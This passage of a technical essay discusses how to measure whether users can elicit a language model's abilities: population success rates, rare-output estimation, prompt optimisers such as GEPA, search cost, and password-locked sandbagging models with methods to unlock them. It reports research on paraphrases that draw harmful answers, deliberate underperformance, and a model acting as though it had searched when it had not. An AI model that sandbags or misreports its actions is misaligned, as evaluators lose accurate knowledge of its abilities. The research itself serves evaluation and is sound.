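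"Someone would succeed" is a very weak claim about a model. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, Harding and Sharadin's program that draws every token at random would give the right one-token answer about 150 times in ten million tries. The claim also becomes more likely to be true as a company gains customers, even if the model stays the same.

Estimating the probability that a given user would succeed raises a different difficulty, because one person's attempts may not be independent. Suppose S is 0.01 for each of two models. The first succeeds 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, while the second always succeeds on 1 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. If 299 users each try one independently chosen prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent with either model. But if one user tries the same prompt 299 times, her chance of succeeding at least once is 95 per cent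 with the first model and 1 per cent with the second.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls s(p) the elicitation probability of a query. It defines the aggregate risk as the chance that n queries, each answered once, produce at least one example of the behaviour, or 1 − Π(1 − s(pᵢ)). If the queries are independent draws from the population, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ. The paper defines the behaviour frequency as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the behaviour frequency is 0 for the first of the two models above and 0.01 for the second, so it distinguishes the two models, which S does not.

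### Estimating what nobody has seen

Sampling prompts at random fails when S is very small. If S is one in a billion and the tester can run only 65,536 queries, the estimate will nearly always be zero, as it would be if S were one in a trillion.

One solution is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distorted population and then corrects for the distortion. Suppose a model produces some output exactly when the prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. A tester could draw prompts from a population in which half contain the word. Prompts with the word are then 500,000 times too common, so each one that produces the output counts as 0.000002 of a success. If 500 of 1,000 prompts produce it, the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, the true probability.

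Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two versions of this method on small models with one, two and four layers. One raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the score of the target output. The other moves from prompt to prompt by swapping tokens and spends more of its time on prompts that give the target a high score. They compared these with a method that never has to find a working prompt. It works on the vector from which the model scores the next token, in four steps:

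1. Record this vector for n ordinary prompts.
2. Split each vector into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every such part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors from n prompts.
4. Count the share of these vectors that would make the target the top-scoring token.

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

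Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of the target tokens, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The rarest targets should appear only about four times in a sample of that size, so their measured probabilities are noisy. Each estimation method could use 65,536 model calls. Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than the recombination method, which beat a simple baseline.

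That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many of the estimates were zero, where their loss function is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. A tester who needed the method would not have those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs because it failed to find any input that triggered them. The recombination method avoided this but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

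Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be reached through six stages that each have a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal vectors closest to producing the target and replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors. It then multiplies the proportions that survived each stage to estimate the probability. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models and performed about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who wants to claim that users will not reach an ability should probably prefer overestimates.

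All of this applies to a user population only if someone can describe the population mathematically. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton drew each token separately, so their "English" inputs were strings of unrelated words. The outputs were also single tokens. Still, with the recombination idea, one can sometimes estimate S without a working prompt. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

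### Forecasting from the best queries so far

Jones and colleagues take another route. They measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolate to the highest one that a much larger set would contain. The method has four steps:

1. Draw m queries, such as 1,000, and find the elicitation probability of each. This can be the probability that the model assigns to one specific answer, or the share of many sampled answers that show the behaviour.
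2. Convert each probability s into a score, ψ = −log(−log s), which rises as s rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. The score there is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the best of n queries. (The paper prints log n − b, which is a sign error.)

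Extrapolating the straight line assumes that the exponent of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 per cent, for the best of 10,000 queries and 1.7 per cent for the best of 100,000.

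They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries that another language model had written. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how effective the best of up to 90,000 queries would be. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). It underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for extrapolating from the ten highest scores. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20.

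The forecasts depend on ten data points, so a different sample of queries can change them a lot. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

Another option is to estimate each elicitation probability with less computation. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's internal signals that makes it more likely to give harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and reweight the results as in importance sampling. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. The method requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original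 model and, at intervals, shift their sampling towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

### How much the wording matters

Because these estimates take less computation, researchers can compare many wordings of one request. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, with no attempt to trick the model under test. One question was about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to the original wording with an estimated probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For one paraphrase, which included the words "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the probability was 0.28.

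That paraphrase was the most effective of the 25, so it exaggerates the typical change, but it also dominates the sum. If users were equally likely to write each of the 25 paraphrases, S would be at least 0.28/25, or about 1.1 per cent, even if the other 24 never worked. An estimate from the original wording alone would be too low by a factor of more than 80,000.

Greedy decoding misses many of the harmful answers that sampling finds. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 questions, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the questions in 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. Refusal training mainly affects whether a model attempts a task, so the experiments measure how often a wording gets a model to try. The effects might be smaller for tasks that a model always attempts.

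On ordinary test questions, rewording seems to have a smaller average effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the multiple-choice science questions in the ARC benchmark lowered the accuracy of two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Before paraphrasing, Mistral scored 84 per cent on the easy set and Qwen scored 90. Some of the drop could be due to the models having seen the original questions in training.

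Changes to the answer options have similar effects. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced each correct option on the easy ARC set with the paraphrase to which the model gave the highest score, and accuracy rose by about 8 per cent for a model with one billion parameters and 14 per cent for larger ones. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent. Users rarely write answer options, so these results are evidence more about benchmarks than about users' prompts.

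*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that language proficiency, cultural background and dialect affect how people phrase a question. If a model does worse on the phrasing of non-native speakers, S is lower for them than for other users, and an average over all users will not show the difference.

### Samples of real prompts

The most direct evidence about a population is a record of what its members wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used such records to predict how often new models would misbehave. They took conversations users had held with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The same procedure would estimate S if the checker looked for correct answers instead.

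The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across 60 predictions, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But in the one test where the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They did better mainly for behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half.

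The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from the choice of conversations. If the environment had been reproduced perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly strong evidence that one model's users write prompts much like those written by its successor's users a few months later.

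However, the sample excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and anyone who reached the models through Codex or the programming interface. Many of the most skilled users probably belong to these groups. Older public data also gave less accurate estimates. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

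Random samples also miss rare events. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to contain failures and then correcting for the bias, which is another use of importance sampling.

Usage records have another weakness when used to study capabilities. People tend to stop asking for things they believe a model can't do, so one model's records may contain few requests for something its successor does well.

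### Skilled users and official standards

An average over all users can hide a small group of experts. Suppose ordinary users succeed at a task 2 per cent of the time and experts 90 per cent, and that one user in 100 is an expert. S for the whole population is then about 2.9 per cent, which describes neither group. Treating experts as a second population and reporting both figures is more informative.

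Official evaluators tend to start with what skilled prompters can elicit. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its testers that covers prompt design, external tools and "exhausting prompt techniques" that might improve a model's performance. Because the aim is to elicit everything a model can do, the result will be close to the best s(p) that its experts can find, not to an average over users. The Institute also uses elicitation experiments to model threat actors, the people or groups who might misuse a model.

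European rules refer to likely users more explicitly. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to a few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, in order to accurately measure the full range of these "that can likely be attained".

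The word "likely" excludes prompts that nobody would ever find, but the definition doesn't say who would be looking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation methods that match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context. Misuse actors and expected users may be very different groups. The expected users of a chatbot for schoolchildren type short questions, while a potential misuse actor might be a trained chemist, so an evaluator would need to estimate the probability separately for each group.

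The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Companies may show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. None of these passages requires a probability. But the glossary describes one population in detail, the attackers in hostile operations against companies. They are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on one operation. An evaluator could describe a population of skilled prompt writers just as precisely.

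### The plain question, the worked examples and the manual

Three of the six test prompts show how S depends on the population. The table uses invented shares for two groups that both want to add two-digit numbers. One group, the specialists, builds teaching software with language models. Decoding is greedy, and the figures are for first attempts.

| The model adds correctly | S, ordinary users | S, specialists |
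|---|---|---|
| When asked the plain question | 99% | 99% |
| Only after worked examples | 0.5% | 40% |
| Only after an expert manual | 0.001% | 5% |

The first model succeeds with nearly everyone, but the second succeeds with one ordinary user in 200, so 598 such users would have to try it for a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets a correct sum. Repeating the plain question would not help them, because greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer each time. However, a persistent user might add some solved sums after the first failure, so a figure for first attempts may underestimate her chances.

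Almost nobody would write the manual word for word, but many different manuals would presumably work, and users can paste in a manual they didn't write. If one user in 1,000 is a specialist, specialists would account for about five sixths of successes with this model. The figures would also change quickly if a popular website published the manual. S therefore describes a particular population at a particular time, even if the model never changes.

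Almost everyone knows how to ask for addition, but few people ever ask for a date to be converted from the French Republican calendar to the Maya Long Count. Suppose a model always does this conversion correctly when asked plainly, but only one prompt in a billion asks for it. If D covered all prompts on all subjects, S would be one in a billion, and the conversion would look harder to reach than a sum that requires a manual. The definition above restricts the population to people who want the task done, which raises S to 1.

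The restriction makes S hard to estimate. If the records contain three such requests and the model got them all right, the true value could still be as low as 37 per cent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Those three people may also be historians, who phrase the question better than others would. If nobody has ever asked, an evaluator has to recruit people and have them write the prompt they would use. The result then depends on whom the evaluator recruits and on how the instructions describe the task, because recruits may copy the wording of the instructions.

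## The cost of searching for the prompt

People whose first prompt fails often try again, and some use a program to search for one that works. Search cost is the number of queries, the amount of computation or the human time it takes to find an eliciting prompt. It can distinguish between two prompts that no user would write unaided if a program could find one in minutes but would need centuries to find the other.

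### What to count

Queries are the easiest unit, but researchers count them differently. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes a program of the same name that improves prompts automatically, and it counts rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, which may involve several calls to the model. One of the paper's test systems looks up Wikipedia articles to check a claim and calls the model in four steps, so its budget of 7,051 rollouts could mean about 28,000 calls.

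GEPA's budget also excludes the language model calls that write new prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, where the budget for their own program, BudgetAPO, includes only the calls that score a prompt on sample problems.

Measuring search cost in dollars puts all the calls on one scale, although prices change. GEPA's searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost Agrawal et al. $86, or about $14 for each of six tasks. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer pays for processor time instead, and may do calculations inside the model that can't be bought as queries.

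Figures for expert hours are the hardest to find because reports of automatic searches rarely include the time a person must spend writing the starting prompt, collecting problems with known answers and deciding how to score the attempts.

### Who is searching, and with what

The number of queries needed to find a prompt depends on the search algorithm. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA needed about 500 queries to match the score that BudgetAPO reached with 100.

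The amount of searching needed also depends on the searcher's access to the model. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of the correct sum, 57, from 1 to 20 per cent, while the wrong answer 58 remains the most probable. A searcher who sees only the model's text under greedy decoding learns nothing, because the model still writes 58. A searcher who also sees the probabilities can tell that the change helped. With the model's weights, the searcher can calculate which replacement tokens are likely to help before trying them.

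What the searcher already knows matters just as much. Someone who knows that a model responds to solved examples will try them first, and someone who has been told the password needs only one query.

The effort a search takes to find a working prompt is an upper bound on the minimum effort needed. If one program finds a working prompt after 5,000 queries, a better program might need 50. But the minimum over all programs is trivial, because some program tries the right prompt first. The measured effort is informative only if the searcher chooses the program before knowing which prompt works. Ideally, the same program should also have to work on many models or tasks.

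### How prompt optimisers work

Researchers have automated prompt search since at least 2022. Liu et al. and Agrawal et al. review the earlier methods. APE (2022) has a language model propose many prompts and keeps the best. GrIPS (2023) edits the wording of an existing prompt. ProTeGi (2023) has a model describe what went wrong and revise the prompt to fix it. OPRO shows a model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. MIPROv2 (2024) searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, using the scores so far to choose which combination to try next.

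GEPA combines several of these ideas. It needs a set of training problems, a separate set of validation problems, and a scoring rule, preferably one that explains in words what was wrong with an answer. The search works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation problem.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool. Only prompts that have the best score on at least one validation problem are eligible, and those that lead on more problems are more likely to be picked.
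3. Run it on three training problems and save the model's reasoning, answers, scores and feedback.
4. Have a language model read these records and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three problems. If it does better than the old one, score it on every validation problem and add it to the pool.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the highest average validation score.

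The rule in step 2 keeps prompts that are good at different things. A search that always rewrites the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck. In a comparison on four tasks, that kind of search gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, while GEPA gained 12.44.

One of the starting prompts was a single line that told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, which included looking up the population of a whole region when the summary covers only one parish. This is partly by design, because GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include specialised facts about the task. An optimised prompt may therefore supply some of the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

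The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. For comparison, it includes a version that the team trained further by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make successful answers more likely. That training used 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Starting prompt | After GEPA | GEPA's rollouts | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several articles (HotpotQA) | 42.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 | 43.33 |
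| Precise formatting instructions (IFBench) | 36.90 | 38.61 | 3,593 | 35.88 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 | 38.67 |
| Hiding private details in requests (PUPA) | 80.82 | 91.85 | 2,426 | 86.66 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.33 | 32.00 | 1,839 | 38.00 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.70 | 51.95 | 1,839 | 51.26 |

The gains range from under 2 points to 20. The test problems were separate from those used in the search, so choosing the best of many prompts does not explain the gains. The search helped least on IFBench and the two mathematics tasks, and reinforcement learning did better on competition problems.

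A higher score may also come from something other than the skill a test is meant to measure. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares existing methods and reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. Manual prompt writing gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as writing exact values instead of decimals. Some of the gain therefore came from answers that had previously been nearly right but in the wrong form.

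### Success against budget

Let A(b) be the average success rate, on new problems, of the prompt that a given search program returns after b queries. Plotting A(b) against b gives a budget curve, which is more informative than a single query count because success is usually a matter of degree. The curve also shows when further searching stops helping. On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, and the remaining 2,915 in its budget produced no better one.

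GEPA's curve is nearly flat at the start. Liu and colleagues gave six optimisers 250 queries each on seven benchmarks with five models. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86 per cent of its runs, and its average score was 59.9 per cent, compared with 59.0 for the starting prompt. This is probably because validation uses so many queries. In the original GEPA experiments, HotpotQA had 300 validation problems, so scoring the starting prompt once would have used more than 250 queries. BudgetAPO reached 63.5 per cent with the same budget, so the flat start is due more to GEPA than to the models.

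BudgetAPO saves queries by scoring prompts on a small set of problems and adjusting its size to the noise in the scores. If scores on individual problems have a standard deviation of σ, the average over s problems has a standard error of σ/√s. To get a standard error of τ, the program needs

s = (σ/τ)².

With τ = 0.10 and a task on which the model is right about half the time, σ is 0.5 and s is 25. BudgetAPO uses 16 queries to estimate σ and 25 to test the starting prompt, then tests two new prompts per round, using 50 queries each round. A budget of 250 queries allows four rounds, or eight new prompts. With s = 10, it would allow eleven rounds, but a worse prompt can easily score higher by chance on only ten problems. Using the same problems for every prompt reduces this risk, since an unusually hard set lowers every prompt's score.

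Other successors to GEPA also find good prompts with less search. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which changes how the search chooses its feedback, used half of GEPA's budget on a dialogue task and found prompts that beat GEPA's full-budget ones by 7.69 points on new dialogues. *ROMA* (2026) reports that a modified GEPA levelled off after 150 evaluations on competition mathematics, compared with 560 for the original. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts the number of full validations from 30 to 20 and gains up to 11.22 points over the starting system. Each paper introduces the method it reports as better, so the advantages may be somewhat overstated. Even so, the results suggest that search budgets measured in 2025 were often several times larger than necessary.

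Longer searches do not always produce better results. *VeRO* (2026) tests a program that improves whole agents (models connected to tools), so the program can change more than the prompt. On GAIA, a test of using several tools in sequence, success rose from 11.9 to 19.5 per cent when the budget quadrupled. It stayed about the same when the budget doubled again, and fell to 17.0 per cent after another doubling. On a customer-service task, success rose over the whole range, from 41.2 to 52.8 per cent, while on science and mathematics questions it stayed about the same. Each point is based on only three runs, so small differences are not reliable.

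A flat curve shows only that one program has stopped finding better prompts; better ones may still exist. The budget also has to be large enough for the plateau to appear. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) set a budget of 5,000 rollouts for each of four web-browsing tasks so that every method it compared would reach its maximum. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's play at tic-tac-toe, but the model remained well short of one of the reference players. The paper concludes that closing the gap requires changing the weights. That may be right, but one optimiser's failure to close the gap is weak evidence for it.

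### Searching for an ability that is known to be there

When a search fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether it missed a working prompt or none existed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, on tasks including programming, mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

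Most of their attempts used fine-tuning. For programming and mathematics, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers were little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred answers, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a full solution does. Training on one group of problems usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each group had its own password.

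Someone who can recognise a good answer but not write one needs a much larger search. To test this case, the team had the locked model generate attempts, scored them and trained the model on the best ones. One version ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. It recovered most of the performance on programming but did poorly on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never produced a correct solution to train on.

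These results do not measure how hard the password is to find, because fine-tuning changes the model and can reveal an ability without anyone finding a prompt that elicits it. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that their models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods, since they made no special effort to make the locks resist prompting. For MMLU, though, the locking data included prompts with a solved example, so that the model would learn to keep giving weak answers when shown one.

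Later studies have recreated the locks in newer models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) contributed a password-locked model and a harder variant made by circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its internal signals move away from their original values. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used four kinds of lock in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All the models kept their accuracy when the prompt contained the right cue, so locking had not removed the ability.

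Several of the newer recovery methods edit a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. They appear to take little effort, but some require knowledge the searcher may not have. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents a method that needs only about 40 pairs of recordings, tested on password locks in eleven models. One recording in each pair comes from the model running with the password, so an outsider without the password could not make it. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also compare a model's signals in two conditions. In their main experiment, they asked it to answer correctly or gave it a reason to answer wrongly, which anyone with access to the weights could do. They then switched off the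 attention heads whose connections had weakened most. In all four models, this recovered more of the suppressed accuracy on average than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 points.

Locks like these may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns of this after recovering abilities by training models built from Llama-3.3-70B. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in a toy task, where small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that first learned the task and were locked afterwards.

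### Measuring gains in training compute

Twenty points on a mathematics test and twenty on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translate such gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Their compute-equivalent gain has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
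2. Measure its performance p* with the improvement, such as a better prompt.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, with solved examples in the prompt than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. Adding the examples was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 175/6.7, or about 26. On two other benchmarks, solved examples had the same effect as only about a 2-fold increase. Prompts that demonstrate step-by-step reasoning were equivalent to about a 9-fold increase on some mathematics problems, but the estimates were much lower when Davidson and colleagues used data from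 newer models.

The measure expresses how much a prompt helps, and the compute and human labour spent finding the prompt have to be reported separately. Davidson and colleagues list the extra compute but do not estimate the labour, which can be large. Solved examples need no further training but make each query use 5 to 50 times as much compute. Another improvement relied on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

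The gain is also hard to interpret when extra training compute barely improves performance. If a benchmark's scores hardly rise with model size, even a small improvement from a prompt is equivalent to a very large increase in training compute. The team extrapolated a gain of 1,200,000 for combining specialised training with a vote among many answers, and they call some of these figures implausibly high. Most of their estimates are lower bounds taken from other people's experiments, and researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their methods do best.

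The calculation fails for a password because step 1 assumes that the model reaches p with as little compute as possible. A locked model was deliberately trained to perform badly, and a far smaller model could reach the same p. If every larger model had the same lock, no amount of compute would reach p* without the password, and the gain would be infinite. If the larger models had no lock, the gain would be about 1, because an unlocked model of the same size would already reach p*.

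### After somebody posts the prompt

Suppose a program runs a million queries to find a string that makes a model add correctly. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the search costs $100. If the searcher posts the string and 10,000 people copy it, the search cost averages one cent per copier, though the copiers pay none of it.

Search cost, like the population success probability, must therefore be stated for a particular date and community. Greenblatt and colleagues include the community in their definition of a hidden ability, which is hidden from a party, such as a developer or an auditor, if some reasonable prompt elicits it but that party does not know which one. By "reasonable" they mean that the prompt doesn't itself supply the ability, as a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating words. An ability can be hidden from the auditor but not from the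 developer, until the developer tells the auditor the prompt.

The date of an evaluation matters for prompting techniques as well as for particular strings. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the paper that popularised prompts with step-by-step reasoning appeared in 2022. An evaluator who tested GPT-3 in 2020 would have had to invent the technique, while one who tested it in 2023 could look it up. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to use the best techniques available, treat the results as lower bounds, and leave a margin for techniques nobody has found yet.

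Prompts found by searching on one model can also work on another, without any search queries to the second model. Agrawal's team took the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 mini. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent, more than the 58.7 per cent that MIPROv2 achieved by searching on GPT-4.1 mini directly.

Reachability can also fall. Liu and colleagues point out that users have to optimise their prompts again whenever a company updates its model, so a posted string may stop working with the next version. Readers of an obscure forum can use a string posted there without searching for it themselves, but other people may find it easier to run the search again than to find the post.

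### The string and the password

Both the machine-found string and the password are short, and almost no ordinary user would write either by chance. Search cost separates them clearly.

The million queries in the example could consist of 100 rounds, in each of which the program tries 200 versions of the string on 50 sums each. At 1,000 queries per second, this takes about 17 minutes. The search is feasible because the program can improve the string step by step, for example by preferring a version that gets 20 of the 50 sums right to one that gets 15. If only a perfect string made any difference, the program would have to try ten-token strings blindly, which would be infeasible.

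If a model responds only to the complete password, a partly correct guess doesn't help a searcher find the rest. Four words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 can form 2,000⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹³ passwords. A searcher who knows the list and the number of words needs 8 × 10¹² guesses on average. These would take about 250 years at 1,000 guesses per second and cost $800 million at a hundredth of a cent per guess. Someone who knows neither the list nor the number of words would need far longer.

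The six-token sentence about the weather is a much weaker password. Its perplexity of 10 gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the reference model. At most a million six-token texts can be at least that probable, because their probabilities add up to no more than 1. A searcher who knew the length and tried texts in order of probability would therefore find the sentence within a million guesses, or 17 minutes. Total surprise thus limits how many blind guesses are needed, although listing texts in the right order would take extra computation. The same limit for the machine-found string is 10⁴⁰ guesses, far more than the step-by-step search needs.

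A searcher with the weights can write out a few correct sums, fine-tune the locked model on them and probably recover its ability to add in minutes, without learning the password. The result needs a control, because a few hundred sums might teach a small model to add even if it could not before.

Anyone who has been told either prompt can use it at once, and the password is easier to remember and pass on. The developers who chose the password never had to search for it. If it leaks, they can train a new version of the model with a different one, and everyone outside the company has to search again.

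## Whether the measures agree and can be combined

The table rates each of the six test prompts on all five measures, for a model that adds two-digit numbers correctly only when given that prompt. "Easy" means easy to reach. The ratings are for ordinary users and a password of four random words from a list of 2,000.

| Prompt | Length | Perplexity | Distance from the plain question | Probability that users write it | Search cost |
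|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Easy: nothing added | Easy: common wording | Easy: no distance | Easy: nearly everyone does | Easy: one query |
| Worked examples | Middling: 18 tokens | Easy: 4.5 | Easy: also about sums | Middling: one user in 200 | Easy: a minute's writing |
| Machine-found string | Easy: 10 tokens | Hard: 10,000 | Hard: no subject at all | Hard: nobody types it | Middling: $100 of queries |
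| Password | Easy: 4 tokens | Middling: 2,000 | Hard: unrelated words | Hard: nobody guesses it | Hard: $800 million of guesses |
| Prompt containing the answer | Easy: 7 or 8 tokens | Easy: plain English | Middling: overrides the question | Hard: the writer needs the sum first | Easy: one query, given the sum |
| Expert manual | Hard: 5,000 tokens | Easy: textbook prose | Easy: all about adding | Hard: one user in 100,000 | Middling: a day's writing |

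The cut-offs are arbitrary. For length, "easy" means at most 10 added tokens and "hard" means more than 1,000. For perplexity the limits are 100 and 5,000, for user probability one in ten and one in 1,000, and for search cost $10 and $1 million. The distance column records a judgement of how close the subjects are, which embedding distance is meant to measure. Edit distance would almost repeat the length column, because nearly all of these prompts are the plain question with text added.

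Length and perplexity don't rank any pair of these prompts in the same order. They rank four of the 15 possible pairs in opposite orders, and in the other 11 at least one measure gives both prompts the same label. The clearest reversal is between the ten-token string, which no one would write, and the manual, which any specialist could write although it is thousands of tokens long.

User probability and search cost agree much better. They rank six pairs the same way and none in opposite ways, which makes sense because a searcher soon tries a prompt that many people write.

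The measures disagree partly because length, perplexity and distance describe one particular prompt, user probability covers every prompt that works, and search effort depends on which working prompt the search finds.

### What kind of number each measure gives

Whether two measures can be added depends on what their numbers represent. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss three main types of scale:

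- An ordinal scale gives only an order. Any change that keeps the order the same, such as squaring a set of positive numbers, loses nothing.
- An interval scale also allows comparisons between differences, as Celsius does for temperature. Its unit and its zero are both arbitrary.
- A ratio scale has a real zero, as length and mass do, so one value can be twice another. Only its unit is arbitrary.

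Token counts, queries and dollars are on ratio scales, since a prompt with nothing added has zero added tokens and 20 tokens are twice as many as 10. However, changing a unit multiplies every count by the same factor, while changing the tokenizer can increase one prompt's token count by half and leave another's the same.

Probabilities are on a stricter scale still. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, calls it absolute because even the unit is fixed.

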